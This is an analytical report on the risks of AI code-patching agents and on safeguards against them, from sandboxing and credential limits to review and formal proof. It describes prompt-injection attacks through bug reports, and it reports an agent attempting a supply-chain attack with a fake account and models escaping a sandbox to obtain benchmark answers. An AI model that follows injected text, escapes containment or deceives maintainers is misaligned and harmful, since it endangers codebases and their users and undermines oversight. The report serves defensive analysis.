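These results may overstate the problem for patches. A multiple-choice question has only a few wrong answers, and one of them may be tempting to anyone, whereas a patch can be wrong in many more ways. If an answer key contains a mistake, two models that both give the correct answer count as sharing an error. The models are also at least a year and a half old.

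Kim and colleagues discuss two other studies with similar findings. Goel and colleagues (2025) used a measure that adjusts for accuracy and also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Wu and colleagues (2024) found that the programs one model writes vary less than those in its training data, and that changing the prompt or the randomness setting did not solve this.

The CWE-bench results allow a rough check on whether models fail at the same security repairs. They imply that Claude Opus 5.5 never solved 52 of the 250 tasks, that GPT-6 Astra never solved 68, and that neither model ever solved 35 of them. If their failures had been unrelated, both would have failed on about 14 tasks (52 × 68 ÷ 250). Much of the difference could be because some tasks are harder than others, and two models that fail on the same task may have written different bad patches.

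In 1Password's study, however, both models made the same error in almost a third of their patches for the Linux flaw Copy Fail. The kernel's maintainers had made it too, so the cause may lie in the code being repaired rather than in anything particular to language models. The other patches did not contain the error, even though each model was repairing the same flaw repeatedly. A shared weakness in a model may therefore affect many codebases without affecting all of them, whereas CrowdStrike sent the same file to every machine.

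### Using one model to check another

Kim and colleagues also tested models as graders of other models. Each grader overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it marked their wrong answers as correct whenever it would have given the same ones. Some graders' overestimates were especially large for models from their own company. Graders also underestimated models more accurate than themselves, because they marked correct answers as wrong when their own answers were wrong.

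In this setting, the share of wrong answers that a grader accepts is

chance that the grader is also wrong × chance that both give the same wrong answer.

Suppose, using invented error rates, that a grader gets 20% of all questions wrong but 50% of those the first model got wrong, because the same questions are hard for both. If they give the same answer 60% of the time when both are wrong, the rate found on Helm, the grader accepts 30% of the first model's errors (50% × 60%). If its errors were unrelated to the first model's and it chose among three wrong answers at random, it would accept only about 7% (20% × 33%). The grader still catches 70% of the errors, so a second model is useful, but it provides less protection than its overall accuracy suggests.

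A patch reviewer has a somewhat different task, because it can look for problems in a proposed fix without first writing its own. Seeing the fix can help, but it can also make a plausible mistake harder to notice.

Kim and colleagues recommend measuring the error rate of each model-grader pair against known correct answers. An operator could do this by planting known flaws in some of an agent's patches and counting how many the reviewer finds. The planted flaws would have to resemble the agent's real mistakes, or the reviewer would appear more reliable than it is.

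The reference answers can be wrong as well. 1Password's graders, whose answer key contained the Copy Fail error, missed most of the patches that repeated it. CrowdStrike's validator, although it was ordinary software, failed in much the same way, because it also relied on a document that agreed with the faulty work. A test that runs the patched program can avoid this if whoever wrote it worked out independently what the program should do, but if the agent that wrote the patch also writes the test, it may repeat its misunderstanding there.

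### Differences between a crash and a hidden flaw

CrowdStrike's fault was obvious within minutes, but a security flaw may go unnoticed for years. Heartbleed, a flaw in the widely used encryption library OpenSSL, reached users in March 2012 and became public only in April 2014. Programs with the flaw worked normally, so users had no reason to suspect anything.

This makes staged release much less useful against subtle errors. Suppose an operator gives a new model to 1% of its customers' repositories on the first day, 10% on the second and all of them on the third. If the model writes patches that break builds, the operator can stop after the first day. If it introduces a weakness that takes a year to discover, all the repositories will have had the model for almost all of that year. Longer stages would help a little, but no operator could wait years before each update. Staged release therefore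 protects against faults that produce an early signal, such as failed tests, rejected pull requests or a sudden rise in fixes that customers undo.

A hidden flaw does no damage until someone exploits it, which gives defenders a chance to fix it first. CrowdStrike's customers had no such chance. But once anyone recognises the pattern, attackers can search public code for it. If the agent signs its commits with its own account, attackers can search its patches first. The operator can use the same record to find and repair the flawed patches.

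Source changes are easier to review and reverse than the CrowdStrike update was. CrowdStrike's customers received the file automatically and could not inspect it first. Most patching agents submit a pull request, which a maintainer can reject without affecting any other project. If a bad patch gets through, the repository still works, and the maintainer can undo the change and release a new version in the usual way.

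Undoing a thousand patches can nevertheless take a long time. CrowdStrike withdrew its file for everyone with one action, but an operator that only proposes changes would have to persuade the maintainers of a thousand projects to accept a correction, which their users would then have to install. An agent with write access could correct the repositories much faster, as long as the operator knew which patches were wrong and the correction did not contain another shared mistake. Reversing a security patch may also reopen the original flaw. CrowdStrike lost only some data collection when it withdrew its file, but a maintainer who finds a weakness in a security fix usually has to write a better one before removing it.

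## How patching agents compare with other targets

Whether patching agents are the most valuable targets depends on an attacker's alternatives, which include companies' release systems, the accounts of people who maintain popular packages, services that store customers' access tokens, and GitHub itself.

Five criteria help compare patching agents with other targets. A target's reach and its power to change code determine how much an attacker can gain. Exposure to text or code from strangers makes a target easier to attack, because the attacker may not need to steal a password first. The time until someone notices the misuse and the ease of replacing credentials determine how long the attacker can continue.

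### The cases so far

| Target | Reach | Power to change code | Exposure to strangers | Time until someone noticed | Replacing credentials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted patching agents | Over 30,000 codebases scanned by Codex Security | Usually propose fixes; credentials may allow more | Constant | No confirmed misuse | Operator can replace its own keys |
| Antivirus engines | Every machine with the product | Installed programs, but not their source code | Constant, often automatic | Unknown for the 2021 attacks | Seldom the problem; vendors send an update |
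| Trivy | Over 10,000 workflow files | None needed, but many pipelines held publishing credentials | Outsiders' pull requests could run code in Aqua's pipeline | About 3 hours | Slow; each victim had to replace its own |
| CodeRabbit | Over 80,000 installations | Commits and release files | Constant; a free trial was enough | No known misuse | Within 3 hours |
| Coding agents in workflows | About 30,300 files for the Claude Code action | Depends on the project | Constant on many public projects | About 8 hours for Cline | Each project replaces its own |
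| Faulty AI patches | Every codebase the agent serves | Whatever the agent can change | None needed | Possibly years | None to replace |
| CrowdStrike's update | 8.5 million machines | None, but it crashed the machine | None | Minutes | None to replace |

In every case, customers had granted the access before anything went wrong. Some had granted more than the job required, since Trivy only had to read code and a review service like CodeRabbit only has to comment on it. The cases differ most in how much control that access gave over source code. CrowdStrike's file crashed millions of machines without changing any program's source, but anyone who stole CodeRabbit's key could have altered customers' repositories.

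CodeRabbit gave an attacker the most power over code, but it was also the quickest to clean up, because one key served all its customers. Trivy's users each had to replace their own credentials. Combining the criteria into a single score would hide this trade-off.

The Trivy scanner could not change its users' code, but in February attackers stole a token from Aqua that let them change Trivy's own code. Pillar Security reports that in under 45 minutes the attackers pushed two commits to the protected main branch and deleted 97 releases. They also published a malicious editor extension designed to make developers' own AI coding agents collect sensitive information.

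### Release systems and package maintainers

SolarWinds sells software for monitoring computer networks. Russian foreign intelligence broke into the company's networks starting in September 2019, according to *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private-Sector Response (infographic)* (2021) from GAO, the US Congress's auditor. In February 2020, the attackers began inserting a backdoor into SolarWinds' Orion product, and the company sent the altered versions to customers as ordinary updates. The security company FireEye detected an intrusion into its own systems in November and later told SolarWinds that Orion was compromised. SolarWinds found evidence that the attackers had been in its systems for at least nine months before a test run in October 2019, so they may have had access for almost two years.

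Like Trivy's attackers, they altered the automated build, where code review could not catch the change. They never changed the source repository, whereas a patching agent's changes at least appear in the repository's history.

Up to 18,000 SolarWinds customers downloaded an affected version, but the company estimates that the attackers hacked fewer than 100 of them. Like Bit9's intruders, the attackers cared mainly about who the customers were, so a patching agent's value to such attackers depends more on whose codebases it serves than on how many.

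Other attackers have spread malware much more widely by stealing package publishers' accounts. Shai-Hulud, a worm that first appeared in September 2025, steals publishing credentials from developers' machines and build pipelines, then adds itself to every package those credentials can change. The counts below are from CISA's *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025), BeyondMachines, Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42, and Elastic Security Labs' *Shai-Hulud strikes again*.

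| Start of wave | How the attackers got in | npm packages affected |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Stolen or phished credentials | Over 500 |
| 21 November 2025 | Over 350 maintainers' accounts | Between 492 and 1,000 |
| 11 May 2026 | Badly configured build pipeline at TanStack, a maker of web components | 169 by the end of the day |
| 19 May 2026 | One maintainer's account | 323 in about an hour |
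| 1 June 2026 | One Red Hat employee's account | At least 32 |
| August 2026 | Account of the maintainer of keyv, a storage library | Over 400 |

TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages* reports that Aikido counted at least 868 packages in the August wave. Elastic Security Labs puts the affected packages' monthly downloads at over 1.3 billion, while *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* (Muncaster, 2026) puts them at over two billion. These download figures don't measure the number of victims, because one pipeline may download the same package many times a day and most of a month's downloads happen before or after an attack.

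Security companies were among the victims. The first wave included packages that CrowdStrike had published, as CERT/CC's *NPM supply chain compromise exposes challenges to securing the ecosystem* (2025) notes.

Attackers who hold credentials from so many separate people are particularly hard to cut off. Xcitium's *Shai-Hulud NPM Malware Attack Exposes 400,000 Secrets and Underscores Supply Chain Risks* (2025) cites research by Wiz showing that over 60% of the npm tokens stolen in the second wave still worked in early December 2025. Unit 42 found that the version of the malware released on 11 May 2026 checked its stolen GitHub token every minute for 24 hours, and deleted the user's files if the token stopped working. Victims therefore had to remove the malware before revoking the token, which gave the attackers more time to use it.

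IntelFusions' *Shai-Hulud victims risk reinfecting their own systems* (2026) reports that the incident response company Sygnia had worked with firms that used their own poisoned packages internally. When these firms restored a cleaned system, it could install the malware again.

### Salesloft's tokens and the GitHub flaw

Salesloft Drift is an AI chat agent for sales teams, which customers connect to Salesforce and other services. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how attackers used stolen Drift tokens to copy customers' Salesforce data between 8 and 18 August 2025, then searched it for passwords and cloud keys that would open other systems. Google knew of over 700 potentially affected organisations, according to CyberScoop.

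Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's tokens on 20 August, twelve days after the theft began. On 28 August, Google confirmed that the attackers had also used tokens for Drift's email connection to read email in a very small number of accounts.

Amiet showed that an outsider could obtain CodeRabbit's access to all its customers, and criminals used a similar collection of credentials from Drift, another AI product. Drift's tokens gave access to customer data but not to source code.

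GitHub has access to far more codebases than any of its customers' tools. On 4 March 2026, researchers at Wiz reported a flaw that let anyone who could push code to a repository, including one they had created themselves, run commands on GitHub's servers. Users can attach short options to a push, and GitHub copied these into an internal message without removing the character that separates the message's fields. A user could therefore add fields, which GitHub's other services accepted as GitHub's own.

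Prompt injection exploits a similar confusion between a stranger's text and trusted instructions, but GitHub could fix its version of the problem by filtering one kind of input.

Wiz's *Securing GitHub* reports that two affected storage servers each held millions of repository entries belonging to other users. The researchers used their own test accounts to confirm, without opening anyone else's code, that an attacker could have read any repository on such a server. The compromised account handles all repository operations, so an attacker could probably have changed code too.

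GitHub reports in *Securing the git push pipeline* that it validated and fixed the flaw on its own site in under two hours. Wiz says the fix came within six hours, which is consistent with GitHub's account. Customers who run GitHub's software on their own servers had to install the fix themselves, and 88% of those installations were still vulnerable when Wiz published its findings on 28 April, seven weeks after the patch.

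GitHub could also check for earlier attacks much more reliably than CodeRabbit could, because a thief's requests would have been hidden among CodeRabbit's own routine ones. The exploit against GitHub forced the server to run code that it never runs in normal operation. GitHub had logged every time this happened, and all of the logged cases matched Wiz's tests.

SiliconANGLE's *GitHub confirms breach of 3,800 internal repos* (2026) reports that in May, attackers copied roughly 3,800 of GitHub's internal repositories after an employee installed a poisoned editor extension. ARY News' *GitHub confirms internal breach caused by poisoned VS Code extension* (2026) traces the extension to a developer at another company, whose system attackers had compromised after the TanStack attack. GitHub said the code its customers store on the platform was unaffected. But the attack had spread from one supplier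 to the next, through a stolen credential or a poisoned tool each time, until it reached the largest code host.

### Arguments for the claim

None of these other targets would offer an attacker quite as much as a patching agent with merge rights. A release system like SolarWinds' has wide reach but does not normally act on text from strangers, so the attackers first had to break into the company. A patching agent may routinely read bug reports from strangers. If it can also merge its own patches across thousands of projects, one well-written report might get a flaw into a program, and the attacker could repeat the method on other projects.

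The attacker's changes would also look normal, because a patching agent is supposed to alter sensitive code, often urgently and with little public explanation while the flaw is still secret. Attackers already imitate AI agents for this reason. Unit 42 found that malware in one of the April 2026 waves pushed files into victims' repositories under Claude's name, with a message about updating dependencies. Anyone can put any name on a Git commit, so the attackers did not need to control a real agent. If they had controlled one, they could also have used its verified account, making the disguise harder to detect.

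LeadDev's *Shai-Hulud shows engineering teams have a new AI security problem* (2026) describes a survey in which 81% of respondents said their AI tools or agents could write to code repositories, and only 7% said their agents were limited to reading. 15% replaced agent credentials on a schedule, and 14% monitored agents for unusual behaviour. Without these safeguards, an attacker who took over an agent might keep its access for a long time.

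Different vendors' agents can also have the same flaw. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) describes Plugin4Shell, a flaw in coding agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, GitHub and Google that researchers at AIR Security disclosed in September 2026. All four agents were supposed to load a fixed, reviewed version of each plugin, but they never checked that the downloaded code matched it. An attacker who found the flaw first could have tried it on most of the market.

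### Arguments against it

Most patching agents only propose changes. LeadDev's 81% figure is consistent with this, because a hosted agent often needs write access even to propose a fix. UpGuard's figure for unreviewed changes, nearly 20% of configuration files, is more relevant.

A code host also has access to more repositories than any agent that works on it. GitHub's servers store every GitHub repository that a patching agent can change, along with hundreds of millions of others.

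The agent could still be the better target if it were much easier to break into. Suppose GitHub is worth 1,000 times as much to an attacker as a patching agent, but an attack on GitHub is 2,000 times less likely to succeed. An attacker who multiplies value by the chance of success, as in Bono's model, would choose the agent. The known flaws don't suggest such a large difference in difficulty, since an ordinary account was enough to exploit both GitHub and CodeRabbit. But these are only two cases, and nobody publishes how many attacks on either company have failed.

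Attackers can also steal the same rights from people. The Red Hat employee's account let them push commits that no one reviewed, and the resulting packages carried valid records of their origin because Red Hat's real pipeline had built them. The account used on 19 May gave them write access to 323 packages at once, more than most companies would let an agent change.

Human and agent accounts aren't always distinct, however. Almost a quarter of LeadDev's respondents said their agents used the same credentials as human developers. At those companies, a thief who steals a developer's token also gets the agent's access, and investigators may be unable to tell whether the developer, the agent or the thief made a change.

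Some attacks that use an AI agent can also work without one. In February, attackers misled Cline's agent and then tampered with a cache, a store of files that automated jobs reuse. In May, the TanStack attackers also tampered with a cache, but they got in through an ordinary pull request that ran their code in the project's pipeline. The poisoned files stayed in the cache for eight hours until the release job used them. The attackers then published 84 malicious package versions within six minutes.

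On this evidence, an agent that only proposes changes is a less valuable target than the code host, a major release system or the account of a prolific maintainer. It is more plausible that a hosted agent would be as valuable a target as these if it could merge its own changes in thousands of projects. No operator has published figures for such an agent. CodeRabbit may be the closest example, since customers can now let it merge low-risk changes automatically, but the company does not say how many do.

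### The search for confirmed abuse

A brief search of news reports and the web up to December 2026 found no confirmed case of an attacker using a patching agent's write access to change someone's code. A longer search might find one, particularly in court records or non-English sources.

The nearest confirmed case is the attack on Cline, whose agent sorted bug reports and did not write patches. The AI Incident Database reports that the attacker used hostile text and a poisoned cache to get the publishing credentials, and that the version released on 17 February also installed OpenClaw, a separate AI agent. According to the advisory in OSV, a database of flaws in open source software, the added installation was the only change. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) reports that about 4,000 people or machines downloaded the version before Cline withdrew it.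 Cline says that the version contained no malicious code, but the attacker could have included something much worse.

Some versions of the Shai-Hulud worm also exploit coding agents. They add configuration files to a victim's repository, and Claude Code may load these files when a developer next opens the project. Here too, the attackers already had write access and used the agent to spread further.

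In July 2026, an AI agent running on Claude Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack on a real project called myNetwork during a test by the UK AI Security Institute. The institute had deliberately given the agent internet access and switched off its cybersecurity safeguards. According to SC Media, the agent used a second, fake account to support its case, but a student stopped the attack. No outside attacker directed the agent, and it had to persuade the project's maintainers to accept its code, as any stranger would.

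The lack of confirmed cases is reasonable evidence that nobody has used patching agents for a large, conspicuous attack. Researchers noticed the November 2025 wave of Shai-Hulud after three days, and Unit 42 documented hundreds of malicious versions on the first day of the TanStack attack. A similar burst of changes from a patching agent's account would probably have become public by now.

It is much weaker evidence against a quiet attack. Codex Security launched only nine months ago, and SolarWinds' customers had the backdoor for about eight months before anyone noticed. An attacker who added one subtle flaw to each of a few important programs could remain hidden for longer, especially if the flaws looked like the agent's ordinary mistakes. A maintainer who found such a flaw might fix it without asking whether someone had caused it deliberately.

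There are also too few agents for the absence of cases to be strong evidence about the risk. Suppose ten hosted agents with write access had each operated for a year. If each had a 1% chance of being compromised that year, the probability of seeing no cases would be about 90%. At a 10% chance, it would still be about 35%. A year without cases is therefore compatible with both rates, although the higher rate would mean an average of one compromised agent a year.

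Attackers may also have ignored patching agents because other targets were easier. As long as one stolen maintainer account can give them access to hundreds of packages in an hour, they have little reason to work out how to mislead an agent whose patches a person will probably review. That could change if package registries make stolen accounts less useful, or if more projects let agents merge their own fixes.

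## Which safeguards would have stopped these failures

Operators can limit what a patching agent can do, check its patches before a merge, and control how the patched code reaches users. Published designs exist for all three. Each would have stopped some of the failures in the earlier cases, but would have made the work slower, more expensive or less convenient. None reliably catches a flawed patch that looks correct.

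On 1 May 2026, CISA (2026) announced joint guidance from cybersecurity agencies in Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), advises organisations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access and to use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, this would rule out using agents to patch most important software, since a task such as repairing a login system is risky and sensitive. In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) was more encouraging. It wrote that agents could greatly help cyber defenders, and advised organisations to begin with lower-risk uses and give agents more autonomy as assurance improves.

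### Proposing without merging

If an agent can only propose changes, a person has to approve each patch. This protects a project from someone who steals the agent's credential only if the credential has the same limit. CodeRabbit mostly posted comments, but its key could push commits to customers' repositories.

An operator can limit the credential itself by giving the agent write access to its own copy of the repository and GitHub's Read role on the original. The agent opens pull requests from the copy. Someone who steals the credential can damage the copy and send misleading pull requests, but can't change the original. If CodeRabbit had worked this way, the key Amiet stole would have exposed private code without allowing changes to it. This safeguard wouldn't have helped Trivy's users, because the scanner needed no permissions of its own.

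Working from a copy is less convenient. Build pipelines usually withhold credentials from pull requests that come from copies, so tests that need a credential can't run automatically. GitHub's *Security Best Practices* explains that GitHub Agentic Workflows, its system for running AI agents in build pipelines, ignores these pull requests unless the owner allows them. An owner who wanted a second agent to review the first agent's patches would have to add an exception.

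### Short-lived credentials for one repository

Suppose an agent has to repair one repository out of many. A small conventional program, the credential broker, holds the operator's long-lived key on a separate server. When the job starts, the broker requests a GitHub token that covers only that repository and the permissions the job needs. The token expires within an hour, and the broker can revoke it sooner if the job ends.

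Credential expiry would have helped most in the long aftermath of the Trivy compromise, when attackers returned to Checkmarx in April and May with old credentials. It does little against attacks as fast as the one on TanStack, where attackers published 84 malicious versions in six minutes, well within the life of a one-hour token. Limiting a token to a single repository still restricts how far such an attacker can go.

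The broker becomes a valuable target, so it should keep the key in a sign-only vault. Microsoft also recommends a separate key for each workflow and alerts when someone uses a key from a new address or in an unusual way.

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid credential doesn't show that an action is legitimate. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the example of an agent with broad write access that installs patches on company devices. An insider without administrator rights asks it to apply a patch and also delete the firewall's logs, and the agent does both because its permissions allow it. A short-lived token with the same permissions would also allow the deletion. The agencies therefore advise operators to grant permissions for each subtask, check them at every request, and keep agents from changing logs.

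### Keeping secrets and write access away from the model

GitHub designed Agentic Workflows on the assumption that an agent will try to misuse whatever it can reach. The owner lists what the agent may do, and a compiler turns the list into an ordinary GitHub workflow. According to GitHub, the compiler also pins the workflow's components to fixed versions and runs security scanners, including poutine, which had found Trivy's weakness months before attackers exploited it.

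GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) describes an agent that runs in a closed container, which lets it read the repository but contains no credentials. A separate proxy holds the key to the language model and forwards the agent's requests. A gateway holds the credentials for other tools, and a firewall restricts internet access.

When the agent tries to post a comment or open a pull request, it can only place a request in a buffer. After the agent stops, conventional software drops request types the owner did not allow, limits the number of requests (to three pull requests per run, for example), and removes credentials and unwanted links. Another job checks for prompt injection and malicious code, as GitHub's *Threat Detection* explains. A separate job with limited write permissions then carries out the remaining requests.

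This arrangement would have stopped the attack on CodeRabbit, which ran a customer's code in an environment that held its secrets. It would also have protected LiteLLM's publishing credentials if LiteLLM had run Trivy in such a container. The isolation has to cover every tool, however. Anthropic had isolated the commands that its Claude Code action ran, but Microsoft's researchers got the key through the file-reading tool. The two jobs must also share nothing that the agent can alter, because Cline's attackers reached the publishing token through a shared cache.

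Isolation can also fail against a capable model. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a test in which OpenAI gave its models a hacking benchmark. The models left their test environment, partly by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in software that OpenAI hosted, and entered Hugging Face's systems to get the solution. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally restrict such activity. Even so, a patching agent is good at finding flaws, so its sandbox may have to withstand a skilled attacker.

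GitHub trades some security for usefulness by letting coding agents read most of the files on the machine they run on, hiding only selected folders, because the agents need its compilers, scripts and other files. A secret in a folder that nobody thought to hide would remain readable. The standard protections also don't cover steps that customers add themselves, which GitHub says need a separate review. The rules for the buffer were still a working draft in October, according to GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026).

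The safeguards are weakest against a flawed patch, because the owner has allowed the agent to submit patches. If a hostile bug report has led the agent to add a flaw, the conventional filters won't detect it. The job that looks for malicious code might, but language models were poor at finding such code in Trad and colleagues' tests.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a simpler test for which permissions an agent can safely combine. Until developers can reliably detect prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of three properties in any one session: it processes untrustworthy input, has access to sensitive systems or private data, and can change things or communicate with the outside. If a task needs all three, the agent must be supervised by a person or through another reliable check.

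A patching agent easily ends up with all three, so its operator has to give something up.

| Property removed | How the agent then works | What the operator loses |
|---|---|---|
| Untrustworthy input | Reads only code and reports from known authors | Strangers' bug reports and much third-party code |
| Sensitive access | Works on public code in a test environment without secrets | Help with private repositories and unpublished flaws |
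| Power to act | Drafts patches that a person checks before they go anywhere | Speed |

The rule would have prohibited the workflows in GitInject that leaked repository tokens, because their agents read strangers' text, could find a token and could post publicly. Microsoft recommends the rule for AI workflows on GitHub.

Applying the rule session by session leaves a gap for patching agents. Suppose one agent reads a stranger's bug report and writes a patch in a sandbox without secrets. A second agent, which never reads bug reports, merges patches into private repositories. Each satisfies the rule if the operator treats the patch as trusted because it came from the company's own agent. But the stranger's text has influenced a patch that reaches the main branch. To close the gap, the operator has to record that the patch came from untrusted text and treat it as untrusted until someone has checked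 it. Meta suggests something similar for an internal coding agent, which would filter its data by author.

Meta says the rule doesn't address agents' own mistakes and can fail if users approve warnings without reading them. It would not have prevented the faulty mruby patch or the CrowdStrike outage.

### Testing a patch

An operator who runs only the original proof of concept will accept many incomplete patches. A better test is to alter the proof of concept in many ways, keep the variants that still crash the unpatched program, and run them on the patched one. On PatchBench, these variants showed that about a fifth of the patches that had passed the simpler test were incomplete. Making and running variants takes mainly computer time, but they are much harder to generate for a flaw that causes no crash, such as a missing permission check.

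The Northwestern study found that a project's existing tests catch much less than a test that maintainers write for the specific flaw. Someone has to write such a test for each flaw, preferably before seeing the agent's patch.

A second model can review patches cheaply. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners suggest that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and that a person also approve those with high stakes. This check is weaker when models share errors, which can happen even if they come from different companies. It is safer to let the second model reject a patch or refer it to a person, but never approve one alone. If it wrongly rejects or refers a patch, the result is a delay, and any flaw it misses still has to get past the other checks.

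### Machine-checked proof

Tests try a limited number of inputs, whereas a mathematical proof can cover every possible input. In November 2026, Google DeepMind proved security properties of libsignal, the code library behind the Signal messaging app. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. With guidance from people, an AI agent used the proof language Lean to write a specification, which states precisely what the program must guarantee. The team also defined what each machine instruction does. Other agents then wrote proofs that the compiled program meets the specification, and Lean's checker accepted or rejected each proof.

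The checker rejects any invalid step, so nobody has to trust the agents that wrote the proofs. The proofs still rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and definitions that people have to trust, roughly one for every 250 of the about 6.5 million lines of proof. The work took four weeks and found no new flaws in the parts it covered, according to the *WIRED* report quoted in Schneier's *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI* (2026). VPNLab.io's *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* (2026) reports that when the team put two long-repaired flaws back into the code, the system proved both versions insecure.

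A patching agent could use the same method by proving the required properties again after each patch. If the patch broke one of them, no valid proof would exist. CrowdStrike's fault would have been a good candidate, because it's easy to state that the sensor must never read past the end of its list of values. A proof of the compiled program could also help against attacks like the one on SolarWinds, because a malicious change during the build produces a different program that the proof doesn't cover. Someone would still have to check that users received the verified version.

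The specification can be wrong, however. 1Password's answer key for the Copy Fail flaw contained a boundary error, and a specification with the same error could have led to a valid proof that a faulty patch was correct. DeepMind's team had people review every specification.

The libsignal proof is also limited to a test program for one-to-one messaging, as EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) reports. It excludes group chats, the mobile apps, key generation and leaks through timing or power use, and it assumes that the underlying cryptography is sound. VPNLab.io quotes Chaudhuri as saying that there is "a long distance to go" before the method can cover all the world's software. For now, proof is most realistic for small, stable components that many others depend on. It wouldn't have prevented the CodeRabbit failure, because Rubocop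 worked as intended.

### Checks on release

A build pipeline can sign a record stating which source code and pipeline produced a program. The user's installer checks the signature and refuses a program without a valid record. This check would have stopped attackers who uploaded files directly with stolen credentials, but not those who took over the real pipeline.

| Malicious release | How the attackers published it | Would a required record of origin have stopped it? |
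|---|---|---|
| Trivy 0.69.4 | Through Trivy's normal release process | No |
| Trivy 0.69.5 and 0.69.6 | Directly to Docker Hub | Yes |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | Directly to PyPI | Yes |
| Red Hat packages, June 2026 | Through Red Hat's pipeline | No |
| LiteLLM, October 2026 | Through LiteLLM's pipeline | No |

The table assumes that every user's installer checks the record, which requires work by both package registries and projects. For a patching agent, such a record would show that an approved pipeline built the program, but not whether the agent's patch was sound.

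Pinning to a fixed version would have protected most of Trivy's users from the redirected tags. Pins need regular updates, and they fail if the software doesn't check what it downloads, as in Plugin4Shell.

Staged release would have limited the CrowdStrike outage, and operators of patching agents can use it for new models and instructions as well as code. They also need a way to roll back quickly to the previous version, which the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend for agents that start to behave unpredictably. Rolling back stops new bad patches but doesn't remove those already merged, so the operator has to record which version of the agent wrote each patch.

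### What human review can do

Human review is the main protection against a patch that passes every automatic check. Mierczuk and colleagues raise the strongest objection, which is that judging a complex patch may take as much understanding as writing one. Wheeler quotes their prediction that reviewers will spend most of their time rejecting "an avalanche of unnecessary code". Mierczuk and colleagues still recommend oversight by engineers who know the codebase, because they think highly automated repair is currently more likely to do harm than good.

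OSS-Fuzz, Google's free service for testing open source projects, has reported tens of thousands of bugs since 2016. In *From Finding to Fixing*, Kilian and Ingram (2026) write that finding more flaws adds to maintainers' work and present automated patches as a way to reduce it.

Whether a patch saves time depends on how often it is good. Suppose a maintainer needs *w* hours to write a fix and *r* hours to review the agent's patch, and a share *c* of the patches is good. The maintainer reviews every patch and writes a new fix for each bad one, which takes an average of

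*r* + (1 − *c*) × *w* hours per flaw.

Reviewing AI patches saves maintainers time only if *r* < *c* × *w*, where *r* is the time to review a patch, *c* is the share of patches that are good, and *w* is the time to write a fix. If 26% of patches are good, as in 1Password's study, review must take less than about a quarter of the time needed to write a fix. At PatchBench's best rate of 59%, the limit rises to 59% of that time. A one-line repair that is nearly always right easily meets the condition. The formula is somewhat too strict, because a maintainer who has studied a bad patch will usually write the replacement faster.

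There is little direct evidence on how carefully people review large numbers of AI patches, and the indirect evidence is mixed. UpGuard's survey found that some developers let agents skip review. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents can work faster than people can monitor them. But a student stopped the AI agent's attack on the myNetwork project.

Too many patches can by themselves weaken review. Suppose an agent submits 40 patches a week, a proper review takes 45 minutes, and the team has 15 hours. The team can review 20 patches, so the backlog grows by 20 a week unless reviewers halve the time per patch. If that lowers the share of new flaws they catch from 80% to 50%, two and a half times as many get through. It would be better to limit the agent to 20 patches a week, starting with fixes for the most serious flaws. The pilot described by Wolf and Cochran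 also reduced the load, by filtering findings before maintainers saw them.

A limit delays some repairs, which gives attackers more time to exploit the old flaws. Suppose an agent's patch adds a new flaw 4.5% of the time and reviewers catch 80% of these. Review then prevents a new flaw in 3.6% of patches. If the new flaw would be as harmful as an attack on the old one, review is worthwhile as long as the chance of an attack during the delay stays below 3.6%. Reviewers have about 36 days if the daily chance of attack is 0.1%, which might be realistic for a flaw that nobody else knows about, but only about 17 hours if it is 5%, as it might be for a published flaw.

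The daily chances are invented, and both limits would be shorter because a hidden new flaw is usually less urgent than one attackers already know. The calculation still supports different rules for private and public flaws. For a public flaw, a team can also switch off the affected feature while someone reviews the patch.

The government agencies advise the system's designers or operators to decide which patches need review rather than leave that to the agent. Customers who use Daybreak's automatic review mode therefore need to know exactly which actions it can approve.

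Isbarov and colleagues point out that when a maintainer must approve each run, refusing approval can prevent every attack in their study. But a refused contributor gets no automatic review, and if the maintainer approves a run without noticing the hostile text, the agent is as exposed as it would be with no approval step. The patch therefore still needs review after a maintainer has approved the run.

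### One supplier or several

The CWE-bench results showed that different agents solve different problems, so using several can repair more flaws. OpenSSF, the Open Source Security Foundation, hosts OSS-CRS, a system that runs several bug-finding and bug-fixing tools together and limits how much each may spend. The operator still has to choose among the tools' patches.

Using more suppliers can also give attackers more ways to get in. Suppose an organisation has 500 repositories and each supplier has a 1% chance of being compromised in a year.

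| Arrangement | Average repositories compromised per year | Most that one compromise can affect |
|---|---|---|
| One supplier with write access to all | 5 | 500 |
| Three suppliers, each with write access to all | About 15 | 500 |
| Three suppliers, each with write access to a third | 5 | 167 |
| One better-defended supplier (0.3%) with write access to all | 1.5 | 500 |

Giving three suppliers write access to everything is the worst choice. To choose between the other arrangements, the organisation has to weigh a lower average against a smaller worst case. It can't verify a supplier's 0.3% figure, but it can ask where the supplier keeps its keys, whether it isolates customers from one another, and how quickly it replaced credentials after past incidents.

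The organisation can avoid much of this problem by separating advice from write access. Several suppliers' agents can read the code and suggest or criticise patches, while a small program that the organisation controls submits the patches. A compromised supplier could then steal private code and information about unrepaired flaws, or suggest a bad patch, but couldn't push one. Read access is still a risk, so the organisation might let only one supplier, or none, read its most sensitive repositories.

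### A plan for 500 repositories

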